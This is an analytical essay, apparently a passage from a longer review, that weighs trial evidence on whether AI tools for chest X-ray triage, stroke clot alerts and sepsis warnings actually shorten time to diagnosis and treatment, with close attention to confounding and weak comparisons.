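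Woznitza and colleagues write that the trial showed "conclusively" that prioritisation had no impact on time to CT or diagnosis, which is a little too strong for diagnosis. The ratio of average times to diagnosis was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16), which is consistent with anything from about eight days sooner to seven days later. They designed the trial to detect a ten-day improvement, and it would almost certainly miss a gain of half a day. But the result makes a large benefit unlikely, and none of the five trusts showed any sign of one.

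The later steps had no spare capacity for patients whose reports came early. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza says in *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre. England's lung cancer guidance requires a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Across the trial, only 477 scans met the 72-hour limit, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

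For 53 people with lung cancer, the AI rated the X-ray abnormal but the radiologist's report described it as normal. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both rated the X-ray abnormal. That 68-day gap is more than 100 times what prioritisation saved. Following the AI would not necessarily have closed the gap, because the AI may have flagged something other than the cancer, and tumours that are hard to see probably take longer to diagnose anyway. The researchers knew of only a few definite reporting errors.

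### When a CT scan is ready

An earlier trial tested faster reporting without AI. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) randomised sessions at one London hospital. In some sessions, a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left, and anyone with a suspicious result was offered a same-day CT scan. In the others, a radiographer reported it within 24 hours.

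| | Immediate reporting, same-day CT offered | Standard reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to report | 0 hours | 1 hour |
| Lung cancers | 27 | 22 |
| Median time to diagnosis | 32 days | 63 days |

Reports came only about an hour sooner, which can't by itself explain why the median diagnosis came a month sooner. Same-day CT scans probably explain it, because nobody had to contact the patient, find a slot and bring them back. Fifteen of the people with cancer had their CT scan on the day of the X-ray.

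The estimate comes from 49 cancers at one hospital, so the true saving could be much smaller than 31 days. The slowest quarter of patients also gained much less, waiting at least 70 days with immediate reporting and at least 78 without. Still, the two trials suggest that having the next test ready matters more than getting the report half a day sooner.

AI could trigger that next test. The RADICAL study in Glasgow used the same software as LungIMPACT, but the health board also changed how patients with suspicious X-rays got a CT scan. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff before the change and 14 of them again afterwards. Staff thought the new arrangement largely worked and that eligible patients got a scan within a few days. One patient with lung cancer said they had a CT scan in three to four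 days and started treatment within three weeks.

The change also created work. Some administrative staff had dreaded phoning people about an unexpected scan, and one radiographer estimated that about 10% of patients called back in a panic. Radiologists said the software raised too many false alarms, and one had found several cancers it had missed.

Interviews can't measure how much time the new pathway saved. University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* mentions 87,000 X-rays but gives no results yet for time to CT. Even if that time has fallen, it may be hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the reorganisation. Woznitza and colleagues describe this problem at another Scottish site, where the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the hospital introduced AI. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through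 the pathway.

### Drafted reports and shorter readings

Having AI draft the reports might reduce radiologists' work, which reordering the X-rays does not. At the Singapore hospital, the AI sorted the X-rays and drafted the reports. Eight radiologists read 1,054 X-rays without AI, then read them again with it at least four weeks later.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median reading time, all X-rays | 2 minutes | 32 seconds |
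| Median reading time, normal X-rays | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Median turnaround, critical X-rays | 563 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Median turnaround, normal X-rays | 672 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Average turnaround, all X-rays | 876 minutes | 82 minutes |

Turnaround fell even for normal X-rays, which sorting alone should have delayed. Shorter reading times would help every patient in the queue, much like the 44% reduction in screen-reading workload in the MASAI trial. The hospital's radiologists report about 145,000 chest X-rays a year, so saving a minute and a half on each would free roughly 3,500 hours.

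Shorter readings can't explain most of the 794-minute fall in average turnaround, though. Each reading was about 1.5 minutes shorter, so an X-ray would need some 540 others ahead of it to be read that much sooner, and the eight radiologists read only about 132 each. A more likely explanation is that they read the hospital's live list in the first session and a saved set of X-rays in the second, with turnaround measured from the start of each session.

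The effect of sorting is easier to see within the AI session, where the median critical X-ray had a report 45 minutes before the median normal one. Without AI, urgency made no significant difference to reporting time. There were only 28 critical X-rays, however, and the study didn't follow patients to see whether anyone received treatment sooner.

The fall in reading time is more believable, but it may still be an overestimate. The radiologists had seen every X-ray before, and they had to use the drafting tool, whereas in practice some would ignore it. Sridharan and colleagues also did not test whether the faster reports were as accurate. Reading a normal X-ray in 12 seconds is more efficient only if the radiologist would still notice a faint nodule if there were one.

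### How ten slides become a headline

Small reader studies can produce impressive percentages from very little data. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A domain knowledge enhanced yield based deep learning classifier identifies perineural invasion*, tested software that looks for mouth cancer growing into nerves. Two pathologists timed themselves on ten slides without AI, then on the same slides at least eight weeks later with the AI's labels. They were 15.0% and 23.7% faster in total. The lower rows of this table are calculated from the times the study gives for each slide:

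| | First pathologist | Second pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Total without AI | 708 seconds | 718 seconds |
| Total with AI | 602 seconds | 548 seconds |
| Reported saving | 15.0% | 23.7% |
| Slides that took longer with AI | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Saving without the slide that gained most | 3% | 1% |
| Saving without the slide that lost most | 29% | 37% |

Ten slides are too few to show whether the software saves time, because its effect varied widely between slides. On one slide, the first pathologist took 37 seconds without AI and 126 with it. On another, the second pathologist's time fell from 175 seconds to 12 with AI. Removing a single slide can nearly eliminate the saving or increase it by half. For the first pathologist, a 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from 31 seconds slower per slide to 53 seconds faster, and for the second, from 38 seconds slower to 72 seconds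 faster.

On the slide with the largest saving, the second pathologist had missed the nerve invasion and changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's labels. That correction matters more to the patient than the 163 seconds saved, and an average time would not show it.

Both pathologists also co-wrote the study, and the company that helped develop the software funded it. The times may still be accurate, but these ties are a reason to wait for a larger trial with independent readers before planning staffing around a 24% time saving.

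### When checking takes up the time

A randomised trial in ordinary practice found that AI did not save time in reading lung scans. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* describes the study, which Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues published in March 2026. They randomised 911 people who had a low-dose CT scan at a Seoul hospital as part of a health check. Ten chest radiologists read the scans with or without software that finds, classifies and measures nodules (small spots in the lung).

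| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds |
| People with any nodule reported | 32.6% | 52.9% |
| People with a nodule that needs follow-up or tests | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| People advised to have a follow-up scan | 7.4% | 15.3% |

The 15-second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The researchers suggest that the software didn't fit smoothly into the hospital's image system, and that radiologists looked more carefully when the AI's output affected what happened to the patient. The radiologists also had more nodules to describe.

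The follow-up scans are a larger burden. Among 1,000 people, the AI group would have about 79 more of them, which would take a radiologist about four hours to read. If the 15-second difference is real, the original 1,000 readings would also take about four hours longer. AI that finds more nodules can therefore lengthen the reading queue, although it was meant to shorten it. This could be worthwhile if the additional nodules include early cancers. Nobody in either group had been diagnosed with lung cancer after about seven months, but the groups were too small and the follow-up too short to rule out that benefit.

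Experienced clinicians may save the least time with AI because they check its output more. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics assessed patients' risks with and without an AI that displayed the reasons for its conclusions. Total time did not change significantly, although the clinicians found the work less demanding with the AI. Senior clinicians took slightly longer with it and explored the underlying data more than juniors did, often to challenge the AI's conclusion.

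This makes it harder to save time by having clinicians review AI output. A hospital can speed up approvals by discouraging this sort of checking, but its clinicians then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### Faster answers that are no more accurate

Diagnostic software saved doctors time in the ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), the researchers randomised 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease with their usual resources or with Prof. Valmed, an LLM certified for medical use in the European Union. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

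| | Usual resources | Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 206 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Top diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 39.2% | 49.2% |

The time saving was statistically significant, but neither difference in accuracy was. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds that both groups started at 22–23% accuracy before consulting anything. Looking things up helped, and the benefit of the AI was that it made this faster. In the earlier trial of treatment decisions, by contrast, physicians with GPT-4 took longer.

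Three difficult cases can't show how the software would do on ordinary patients. On its own, the software got the top diagnosis right only 33.3% of the time, the same rate as the physicians who used it. This fits the researchers' finding that many physicians relied on it too much, but with so few cases the match may be a coincidence.

Saving 112 seconds per case helps the doctor more than the patient. A doctor who looks up two such cases a day would save less than four minutes. The patient's wait depends much more on whether the diagnosis is right, because a misdiagnosed patient can spend weeks on the wrong drug. Physicians using Prof. Valmed rated their confidence at 57% on average, well above their 33% accuracy. If that confidence leads a doctor to skip a referral or a confirming test, the right treatment could be delayed by months despite the faster diagnosis.

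## Stroke imaging alerts and the time to clot removal

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning that a clot blocks an artery that feeds the brain. In about 30% of ischaemic strokes, according to *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, the clot blocks a large artery (a large vessel occlusion). Doctors can often remove the clot by thrombectomy, in which a specialist passes a thin tube into an artery, usually in the groin, steers it up to the brain and pulls the clot out.

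Brain cells keep dying until blood flow returns. NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* estimates that every 20-minute delay cuts the chance of a full recovery by around 1%. If that means one percentage point, an hour's delay prevents about 3 in every 100 patients from recovering fully.

Faster AI output should be more likely to speed up care in stroke than in the outpatient services in LungIMPACT, because a stroke centre keeps a team on call for the next step.

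### From the scan to the groin puncture

The steps below are those at four hospitals in Houston, Texas, which used software from the company Viz.ai:

1. Scan. Every patient with a suspected stroke has a plain CT scan of the head and then, immediately, a CT angiogram, which uses dye to show the arteries.
2. Automated detection. The images go to a cloud server, where the software looks for a blocked large artery. Transmission and analysis together take less than five minutes on average.
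3. Phone message. If the software finds a likely blockage, it sends an alert to the phones of the whole stroke team.
4. Human reading. Team members open the images on their phones and check them.
5. Decision. The doctors discuss the patient in a group chat and decide whether thrombectomy is worthwhile.
6. Procedure. The specialist punctures the groin artery.

The software sends the alert without human approval, but clinicians do not rely on it alone when deciding whether to puncture an artery to remove the clot.

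An alert can save more time than the reading takes, because the team can start preparing before the reading is finished. Suppose a radiologist takes 15 minutes to report the scan, the doctors then confer for 10, and the team needs another 30 to come in and prepare the room. In sequence, these steps take 55 minutes. If the team starts coming in after an alert at 5 minutes, while the doctors are still reading and conferring, the procedure can start at 35 minutes. But a false alert can bring in a whole team unnecessarily.

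*Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026), a Swedish study of a different product, found that false alerts were rare. Across 3,031 CT angiograms, the software raised 11 false alerts and found 185 real blockages in large and medium-sized arteries, so well over 90% of its alerts were probably right. It found 64 of the 69 large-artery blockages and radiologists reported 60, a difference that could easily be chance.

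The software tested in *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* did worse. It was faster than radiologists but less accurate, and on its own it would have missed 11 blockages that thrombectomy could treat. A miss does less harm in an alert system than in a reordered worklist, because the patient still goes through the ordinary stroke pathway, provided that nobody takes the absence of an alert to mean the scan is clear.

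### The Houston trial

Hospitals are constantly trying to shorten their thrombectomy times, partly because US certification depends on them, so simple before-and-after studies of AI are hard to trust. In the Netherlands, the median time from arrival to groin puncture fell from 112 minutes in 2014 to 82 in 2017 for patients who came directly to a thrombectomy centre, as Janssen, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) report in *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy*. None of the workflow changes they studied involved AI. A hospital that had installed AI halfway through that period could have credited it with much of the 30-minute fall. The meta-analysis *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* found clearly shorter times after hospitals adopted the software, but it pooled before-and-after comparisons of this kind.

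Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, addressed this with a stepped-wedge trial at the four Houston hospitals. The hospitals switched on the software one at a time between January 2021 and February 2022, so only some of them had it at any given point in the rollout. The order was random, except that the main teaching hospital went last because it had more trainees to prepare. The trial covered 243 patients who arrived through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy.

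| | Before (140 patients) | After (103 patients) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival to groin puncture | 100 min | 88 min | −11.2 min (−18.2 to −4.2) |
| Start of scan to start of procedure | 85 min | 72 min | −9.8 min (−16.9 to −2.6) |
| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 30 min | 28 min | −3.5 min (−9.1 to 2.2) |
| Hospital stay | 7 days | 6 days | −0.4 days (−2.6 to 1.7) |

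(The before and after columns give medians.)

This pattern is consistent with the software saving time. Nearly all of the saving came after the scan, which is when the software starts working. The trial did not detect faster treatment with the clot-dissolving drug, which doctors can usually give based on the plain CT alone.

Allowing for a general trend over time left the estimate almost unchanged at 11.3 minutes, but the confidence interval then ran from 0.5 to 22.1 minutes. With only four hospitals, the trial can't separate the software's effect from other changes over time very precisely. Times were flat within the period before activation and again within the period after it, which is some evidence against a general trend.

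The trial counted only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it can't show how much time the team spent on false alerts. It also can't show whether the alerts led doctors to treat people whose clots they would otherwise have missed, which might matter more than saving 11 minutes.

### What 11 minutes did for patients

By NHS England's rule of thumb, saving 11 minutes should produce about one more full recovery for every 180 patients. The trial could not have detected an effect that small. It measured functional independence after 90 days, meaning that patients could look after themselves despite any remaining symptoms. The share of patients who were independent rose from 32% to 42%, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0).

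From a baseline of 32%, an odds ratio of 0.42 would mean that 17% of patients regained their independence with the software, and an odds ratio of 4.0 would mean that 65% did. The result is compatible with great harm, great benefit or no effect, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out.

The interval is also wider than expected. If outcomes were available for all 243 patients, percentages like these would give an unadjusted interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.6, so the researchers probably had 90-day results for only a minority. Even with complete follow-up, 243 patients would have been too few to detect a small rise in independence. A trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to detect a rise of half a percentage point, and more than 8,000 in each group to detect a rise of 2 points.

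Deaths are harder to interpret. They fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) before activation to 13 of 103 (13%) afterwards, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But treatment was only 11 minutes faster, which should change recovery too little to save the life of about one patient in five.

Some of the fall in deaths probably reflects which patients came in. Clots in the internal carotid, basilar and vertebral arteries tend to be especially dangerous, and they made up 29% of cases before activation but 15% after. Even if patients with these clots were 40 percentage points more likely to die than the others, the change in mix would explain only about 6 of the 19 points. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also mention fewer serious bleeds after treatment, but say the explanation is not clear. They adjusted the treatment times for hospital, date and severity, but not the death rates.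 The fall is very weak evidence that the alerts save lives, though it is a reason to record deaths carefully in a larger trial.

### Did busier group chats mean faster treatment?

If the software works by getting people to coordinate, it should help most where people use it most. Ebirim, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms*, tested this with 101 patients from the Houston trial. For each hospital and week, they counted the app's active users and the comments per patient, then compared both with the reduction in arrival-to-puncture time.

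Each additional comment per patient was associated with a further 2.6 minutes saved (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 5.1). The number of users per patient made no detectable difference. Communication on the app seems to matter more than the number of people using it.

But hospitals were not randomly assigned to send more messages. A well-run team might both write more messages and move patients faster, in which case telling a badly run team to write more would achieve little. The hospital with the busiest chats had a median of 5.8 comments per patient. At 2.6 minutes each, those comments would account for a saving of 15 minutes, more than the average saving in the trial. Either messaging accounted for nearly all of the saving, or the number of comments partly reflects something else about the team.

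The weekly counts also can't show whether the patients whom the team discussed most were the ones it treated fastest, and a comment written after the puncture can't have hastened it. The analysis makes it plausible that the saving depends on how staff use the software, but four hospitals are too few to establish it. (The senior author, Sunil Sheth, who also led the trial, reported consultancy fees from Viz.ai for unrelated work.)

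### Thrombectomy rates in England

In December 2025, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues published a much larger study, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*. It used national records of 452,952 stroke patients at 107 hospitals from 2019 to 2023. Twenty-six of the hospitals, the evaluation sites, introduced software called Brainomix 360 Stroke. Most of these 26 were primary stroke centres, which can scan patients and give clot-dissolving drugs but must send them elsewhere for thrombectomy.

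| Share of patients treated | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombectomy, evaluation sites | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Thrombectomy, other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Clot-dissolving drug, evaluation sites | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| Clot-dissolving drug, other hospitals | 10.0% | 9.2% |

The thrombectomy rate doubled at the evaluation sites, but it was also rising elsewhere as doctors extended the procedure to more kinds of patients. If the rate at the evaluation sites had grown only by the same proportion as elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%. The extra rise is therefore closer to 0.9 percentage points (roughly 140 more thrombectomies in 14 months) than to 2.3.

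That estimate could still be too high or too low. The evaluation sites were not randomly selected and started with a higher rate, and taking part may have prompted them to improve their pathways in other ways. But 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals had also adopted stroke AI by the end of the second period, which would hide some of the AI's effect. NHS England nevertheless describes the comparison group as "hospitals not using the technology".

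### Sixty-four minutes, but compared with whom?

NHS England also announced that patients were getting treatment "more than an hour earlier". The figure behind this is the door-in-door-out time, which runs from a patient's arrival at the first hospital to their departure for the thrombectomy centre. The study did not compare it before and after the software arrived. It compared patients at the evaluation sites whose scans staff had reviewed with the software against patients whose scans they had reviewed without it:

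| Patients at evaluation sites, 2022 onwards | Reviewed with AI | Reviewed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median door-in-door-out time (747 patients) | 128 min | 192 min |
| Had a thrombectomy | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Had a clot-dissolving drug | 17.7% | 9.0% |

Staff used the software for only 53.6% of patients, and the records don't show why. At some hospitals, a doctor may have had to send the scan to the software manually. A doctor who already suspects a large clot has good reason to do that and to call an ambulance quickly. If nobody suspects a stroke at first, the patient waits longer and the scan is less likely to reach the software. The 64-minute gap would then appear even if the software had no effect.

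The figures for clot-dissolving drugs suggest that this kind of selection was strong. Patients reviewed with AI had about twice the odds of getting the drug, even after adjustment for age, severity and other recorded differences. Yet the share of patients who got the drug at the evaluation sites fell after they adopted the software, much as it did elsewhere. It should have risen if the software had caused the difference. Staff probably tended to use the software for patients they already expected to treat.

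Statistical adjustment can't resolve the question because it can't correct for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion. The odds ratio for thrombectomy was 1.57 with one method and 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.58) with another, which weighted the two groups to look alike. The adjusted gap in door-in-door-out time was 91 minutes, even larger than the 64 minutes above, but a few patients waited most of a day or longer, and such waits strongly affect an average.

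The rise in thrombectomy rates is better evidence than the 64-minute figure, because it comes from comparing whole hospitals and doesn't depend on whose scans staff chose to analyse. Slightly more of the patients reviewed with AI left hospital able to look after themselves (47.1% against 45.6%), and 10.5% of each group died in hospital. The choice of scans also affects these recovery and death figures, and six-month outcomes were available for fewer than a quarter of patients.

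Brainomix, the developer, employed four of the study's authors, including the corresponding author, and three of them helped design the study. A fifth author held share options, and three others had consulting agreements with the company. However, the NHS paid for the work, and researchers outside the company ran the analyses and controlled access to the raw data, so the calculations are probably sound. The company's possible influence on the choice of comparisons is more concerning, because the most quoted result comes from the weakest comparison.

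### Detection or communication?

In Houston, each hospital got three things on the same day: the automated alerts, scans on staff phones and the group chat. The 11.2 minutes belong to the whole package. If d is the time saved by alerts alone, m the time saved by shared images and messaging alone, and i any additional saving from having both, the trial measured only the sum:

d + m + i = 11.2 minutes

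There is reason to think m is a large part of it. In the Dutch registry, sharing scans between hospitals through the cloud, with no automated detection, was associated with 8 minutes less from arrival to puncture at the thrombectomy centre (95% confidence interval 3 to 11). Moving patients to the procedure room after one doctor had read the scan, instead of waiting for two, was associated with 19 minutes less. The Houston trial excluded transferred patients like these, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they do show that hospitals can save this much time without AI.

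The app also gave the whole team a live record of each case, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that staff may have moved faster because others could see the delays. They cite an earlier study in which sending out treatment times by pager was enough to make treatment faster.

There is also good reason to credit detection. The alert often arrived before the scan was available on the hospital's own viewing system, and a group chat can't begin until somebody notices the clot. The value of detection must depend on who else is looking at the scan. In England, AI use was much more strongly linked to thrombectomy at primary centres (odds ratio 2.34) than at comprehensive centres (1.28), which have more specialists on site. But primary centres also gain most from being able to show a scan to a distant specialist, so either detection or image sharing could explain the difference.

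A hospital with fast specialists and good communication may have little left to gain from AI tools. *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers* (Mann, 2026) reports on 876 patients at a busy New York centre that had already invested heavily in its stroke pathway. After the centre adopted several AI tools, neither the time from imaging to treatment nor where patients went on discharge changed significantly. This was another before-and-after comparison, of patients from 2014 to 2018 with patients from 2021 to 2024. Other changes over those years could have hidden a benefit, just as such changes can create an apparent benefit in other studies.

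Hospitals often change even more at once than Houston did. AuntMinnie's *Viz.ai highlights study results presented at ISC 2026* reports that a primary centre in California cut its door-in-door-out time from 202 minutes to 113 after combining the software with standardised transfer protocols and a partnership with a larger centre. The two times alone cannot show which of the three changes mattered.

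Separating d from m would take a factorial trial, in which hospitals are randomised to each part of the package independently:

| Time saved | No automated alerts | Automated alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual phone calls and image viewer | 0 (baseline) | d |
| Shared images and messaging | m | d + m + i |

In the group with messaging but no alerts, a doctor who spots a clot would start the group chat by hand. A cheaper version of the trial would give every hospital the messaging and switch only the alerts on and off, much as LungIMPACT did with its worklist notifications. Each on or off period should probably last months instead of days. The Houston researchers decided against randomising individual patients because they feared that staff who didn't know whether to expect an alert might treat patients less safely.

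Such a trial would have to be much larger than Houston's. Judging by how much times varied there, detecting a 5-minute effect of alerts alone would take over 400 patients in each group, and more to allow for differences between hospitals. The trial should also follow every patient with a large clot, treated or not, and record when a person first recognised the clot. If the doctor at the scanner had usually seen it before the alert arrived, automated detection can't have saved much time.

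The easiest time to run a trial of stroke alerts in England may have passed. By summer 2024 the NHS had rolled out AI decision support to all of its stroke centres, so a trial there would now have to switch alerts off. That is harder to justify to patients than delaying their introduction, even though nobody yet knows how much of the time saved is due to the alerts.

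## Sepsis alerts and the time to antibiotics

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that at least 1.7 million US adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital. Patients can deteriorate within hours, so an alert that led to earlier antibiotics could plausibly save many lives.

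No single test shows sepsis the way a scan shows a blocked artery in a stroke patient. Its signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, have many other causes. Blood cultures take a day or more and are often negative even in septic patients. Doctors therefore have to start treatment on suspicion, and researchers who later count the cases get different totals depending on how they define sepsis.

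Older alerts apply simple rules. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* describes one that goes off when a patient has two of four warning signs. Many patients meet that threshold at some point in an ordinary hospital stay. Machine learning models use far more information and are meant to raise fewer false alarms.

### From patient data to an antibiotic order

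The best-known of these models is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and the company Bayesian Health sells. It works like this:

1. Data. The software reads vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history from the electronic record.
2. Risk score. The model estimates the patient's risk and updates it as new data arrive. At one hospital, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it also waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting, because clinicians had asked for that.
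3. Flag. If the score passes a threshold, an icon appears beside the patient's name. It doesn't block the screen.
4. Evaluation. A clinician opens the alert, reads the reasons for it, and records whether the patient seems to have sepsis. This either confirms or dismisses the alert.
5. Order. A clinician who suspects sepsis orders tests, fluids and antibiotics.

The software can't order an antibiotic, so any time it saves depends on how quickly somebody completes the last two steps.

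### What the TREWS studies compared

Adams and colleagues published the main TREWS study in 2022. The software monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply that roughly 14% of these patients died, compared with 18% of the others.

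In a companion analysis by the same team, septic patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than the rest. The difference was 1.12 hours for all alerts that clinicians evaluated within three hours, including those they dismissed.

The studies compared patients whose clinicians responded promptly to an alert with patients whose clinicians did not. Because every patient had an alert, the studies can't show what would have happened without the software.

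An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 septic patients set off an alert that has no effect on anyone's care. Half have obvious sepsis, get antibiotics after one hour and have a 12% risk of death. The other half have a confusing mix of problems, wait four hours and have a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the confusing ones:

| | Patients | Average time to antibiotics | Deaths |
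|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed promptly | 550 (400 obvious) | 1.8 hours | 14.2% |
| Alert not confirmed promptly | 450 (100 obvious) | 3.3 hours | 18.2% |

The alert appears to save an hour and a half and cut deaths by 4 percentage points, even though it has no effect. Quiet wards and good teams could produce the same pattern, because staff with time to answer an alert also have time to watch the patient.

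### Adjustments and replies

The TREWS researchers tried to deal with this by excluding patients who already had an antibiotic order when the alert fired and by adjusting the mortality figures for how patients presented and how ill they were. The companion analysis also accounted for the time of day, the number of recent alerts and admissions, and the clinician's experience with the tool.

The researchers also reply that age was the only patient characteristic they found to be linked to whether a clinician evaluated the alert within three hours, which suggests that clinicians did not open only the alerts for obvious cases. They add that some clinicians may have acted on an alert without recording anything in the tool. Those patients would count as unconfirmed, making TREWS look less useful than it was.

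The first reply is stronger for evaluation than for confirmation, and the mortality result depends on confirmation. In the team's own data, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a septic patient's alert when the patient lacked the key symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, and in the evening or at night. They also dismissed more alerts for younger patients, which would shift the comparison in the opposite direction. As in the English stroke study, adjustment can only account for recorded factors.

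The fall in mortality also looks too large to be explained by the time saved. In a 2017 study of about 49,000 patients in New York State, Christopher Seymour and colleagues found that the odds of death rose by about 4% for each hour's delay in antibiotics. At that rate, saving 1.85 hours would reduce mortality from 17.6% to about 16.6%, a fall of 1 percentage point instead of the observed 3.3. CIDRAP gives a figure of 8% lower survival per hour, but that would imply a fall of well over 10 points, which doesn't match the TREWS data either. Prompt confirmation may have helped in other ways, such as earlier fluids, but differences between the patients could easily account for much of the gap.

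In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI in live use and rated the mortality study at serious risk of bias for this reason. They considered the other two non-randomised studies less vulnerable because those compared patients regardless of how clinicians responded.

One of the two studies covered general deterioration rather than sepsis. Software at 19 US hospitals sent hourly scores to remote nurses, who called the local team when they were worried. Among patients who crossed the alert threshold, 30-day mortality was 16% lower at hospitals with the system than among similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. The other study found that sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower after two emergency departments adopted a model called COMPOSER, but it had no comparison hospitals.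 TREWS could have been compared with hospitals still waiting for its alerts, since the team ran it silently at each hospital before switching it on.

### The 2026 clearance

On 30 April 2026 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, the commercial successor to TREWS. Bayesian Health (2026) announced this on 12 May as the first clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor. A 510(k) clearance requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not require proof that it improves patient outcomes.

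The evidence summary from FDA (2026) describes a test of accuracy on 7,732 hospital stays at four hospitals. Physicians reviewed the records of possible cases to decide who had been septic and when it began:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Septic stays flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) |
| Non-septic stays with no flag | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) |

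The device missed its target for the first measure because its confidence interval, which was supposed to lie entirely above 80%, ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA accepted the device based on its overall performance, noting that it monitors all adult patients, of whom only about 3% were septic. The older device's flags are more likely to be right because it covers only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis.

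Press coverage of this clearance included two claims that the FDA summary does not support. CIDRAP writes that the system flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, and epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) mentions an 18% reduction in sepsis mortality. The summary contains no data on deaths, treatment, or when clinicians first suspected sepsis, and it counts a flag as correct even if it appeared as late as 24 hours after sepsis began.

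### Trials that compared everyone

A fairer test is to show the alert for only some patients, then compare everyone in the two groups, whatever their clinicians did. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024) did this with reminder pages. The SCREEN trial, led by Yaseen Arabi and summarised by Critical Care Reviews, tested a simple rule on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. Taj and colleagues describe two emergency department trials, one at MetroHealth in Cleveland and one in Thailand. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, covers another trial, by Scott and colleagues.

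| Trial | Machine learning? | Measure | With alert | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder pages | No | Complete orders on time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| MetroHealth | Yes | Median time to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Thailand | Yes | Antibiotics within an hour | 68.4% | 60.1% (rule-based alert) |
| Scott and colleagues | Yes | Early sepsis treatment | 39.0% | 38.9% |
| SCREEN | No | New antibiotics on the ward, if alert triggered | 80.8% | 72.2% |

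The paging trial tested reminders to treat sepsis, not detection, because a clinician had already judged sepsis likely. The page went out only if part of the standard three-hour treatment was still missing as the deadline approached. The hospital sent pages in alternate weeks, and 1,377 patients qualified for one. The reminders worked, but about 70% of patients in the paging weeks still lacked complete orders on time.

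Mortality in the paging trial was 8.4% with reminders and 8.3% without, but this doesn't show that faster treatment fails to reduce mortality. Reminders led to only 5.6 more patients in every 100 receiving complete care on time. Even if timely care had saved all of those patients who would otherwise have died, mortality would have fallen by about half a percentage point. The trial couldn't reliably detect a change that small, since the confidence interval for the difference extends about 3 points in each direction.

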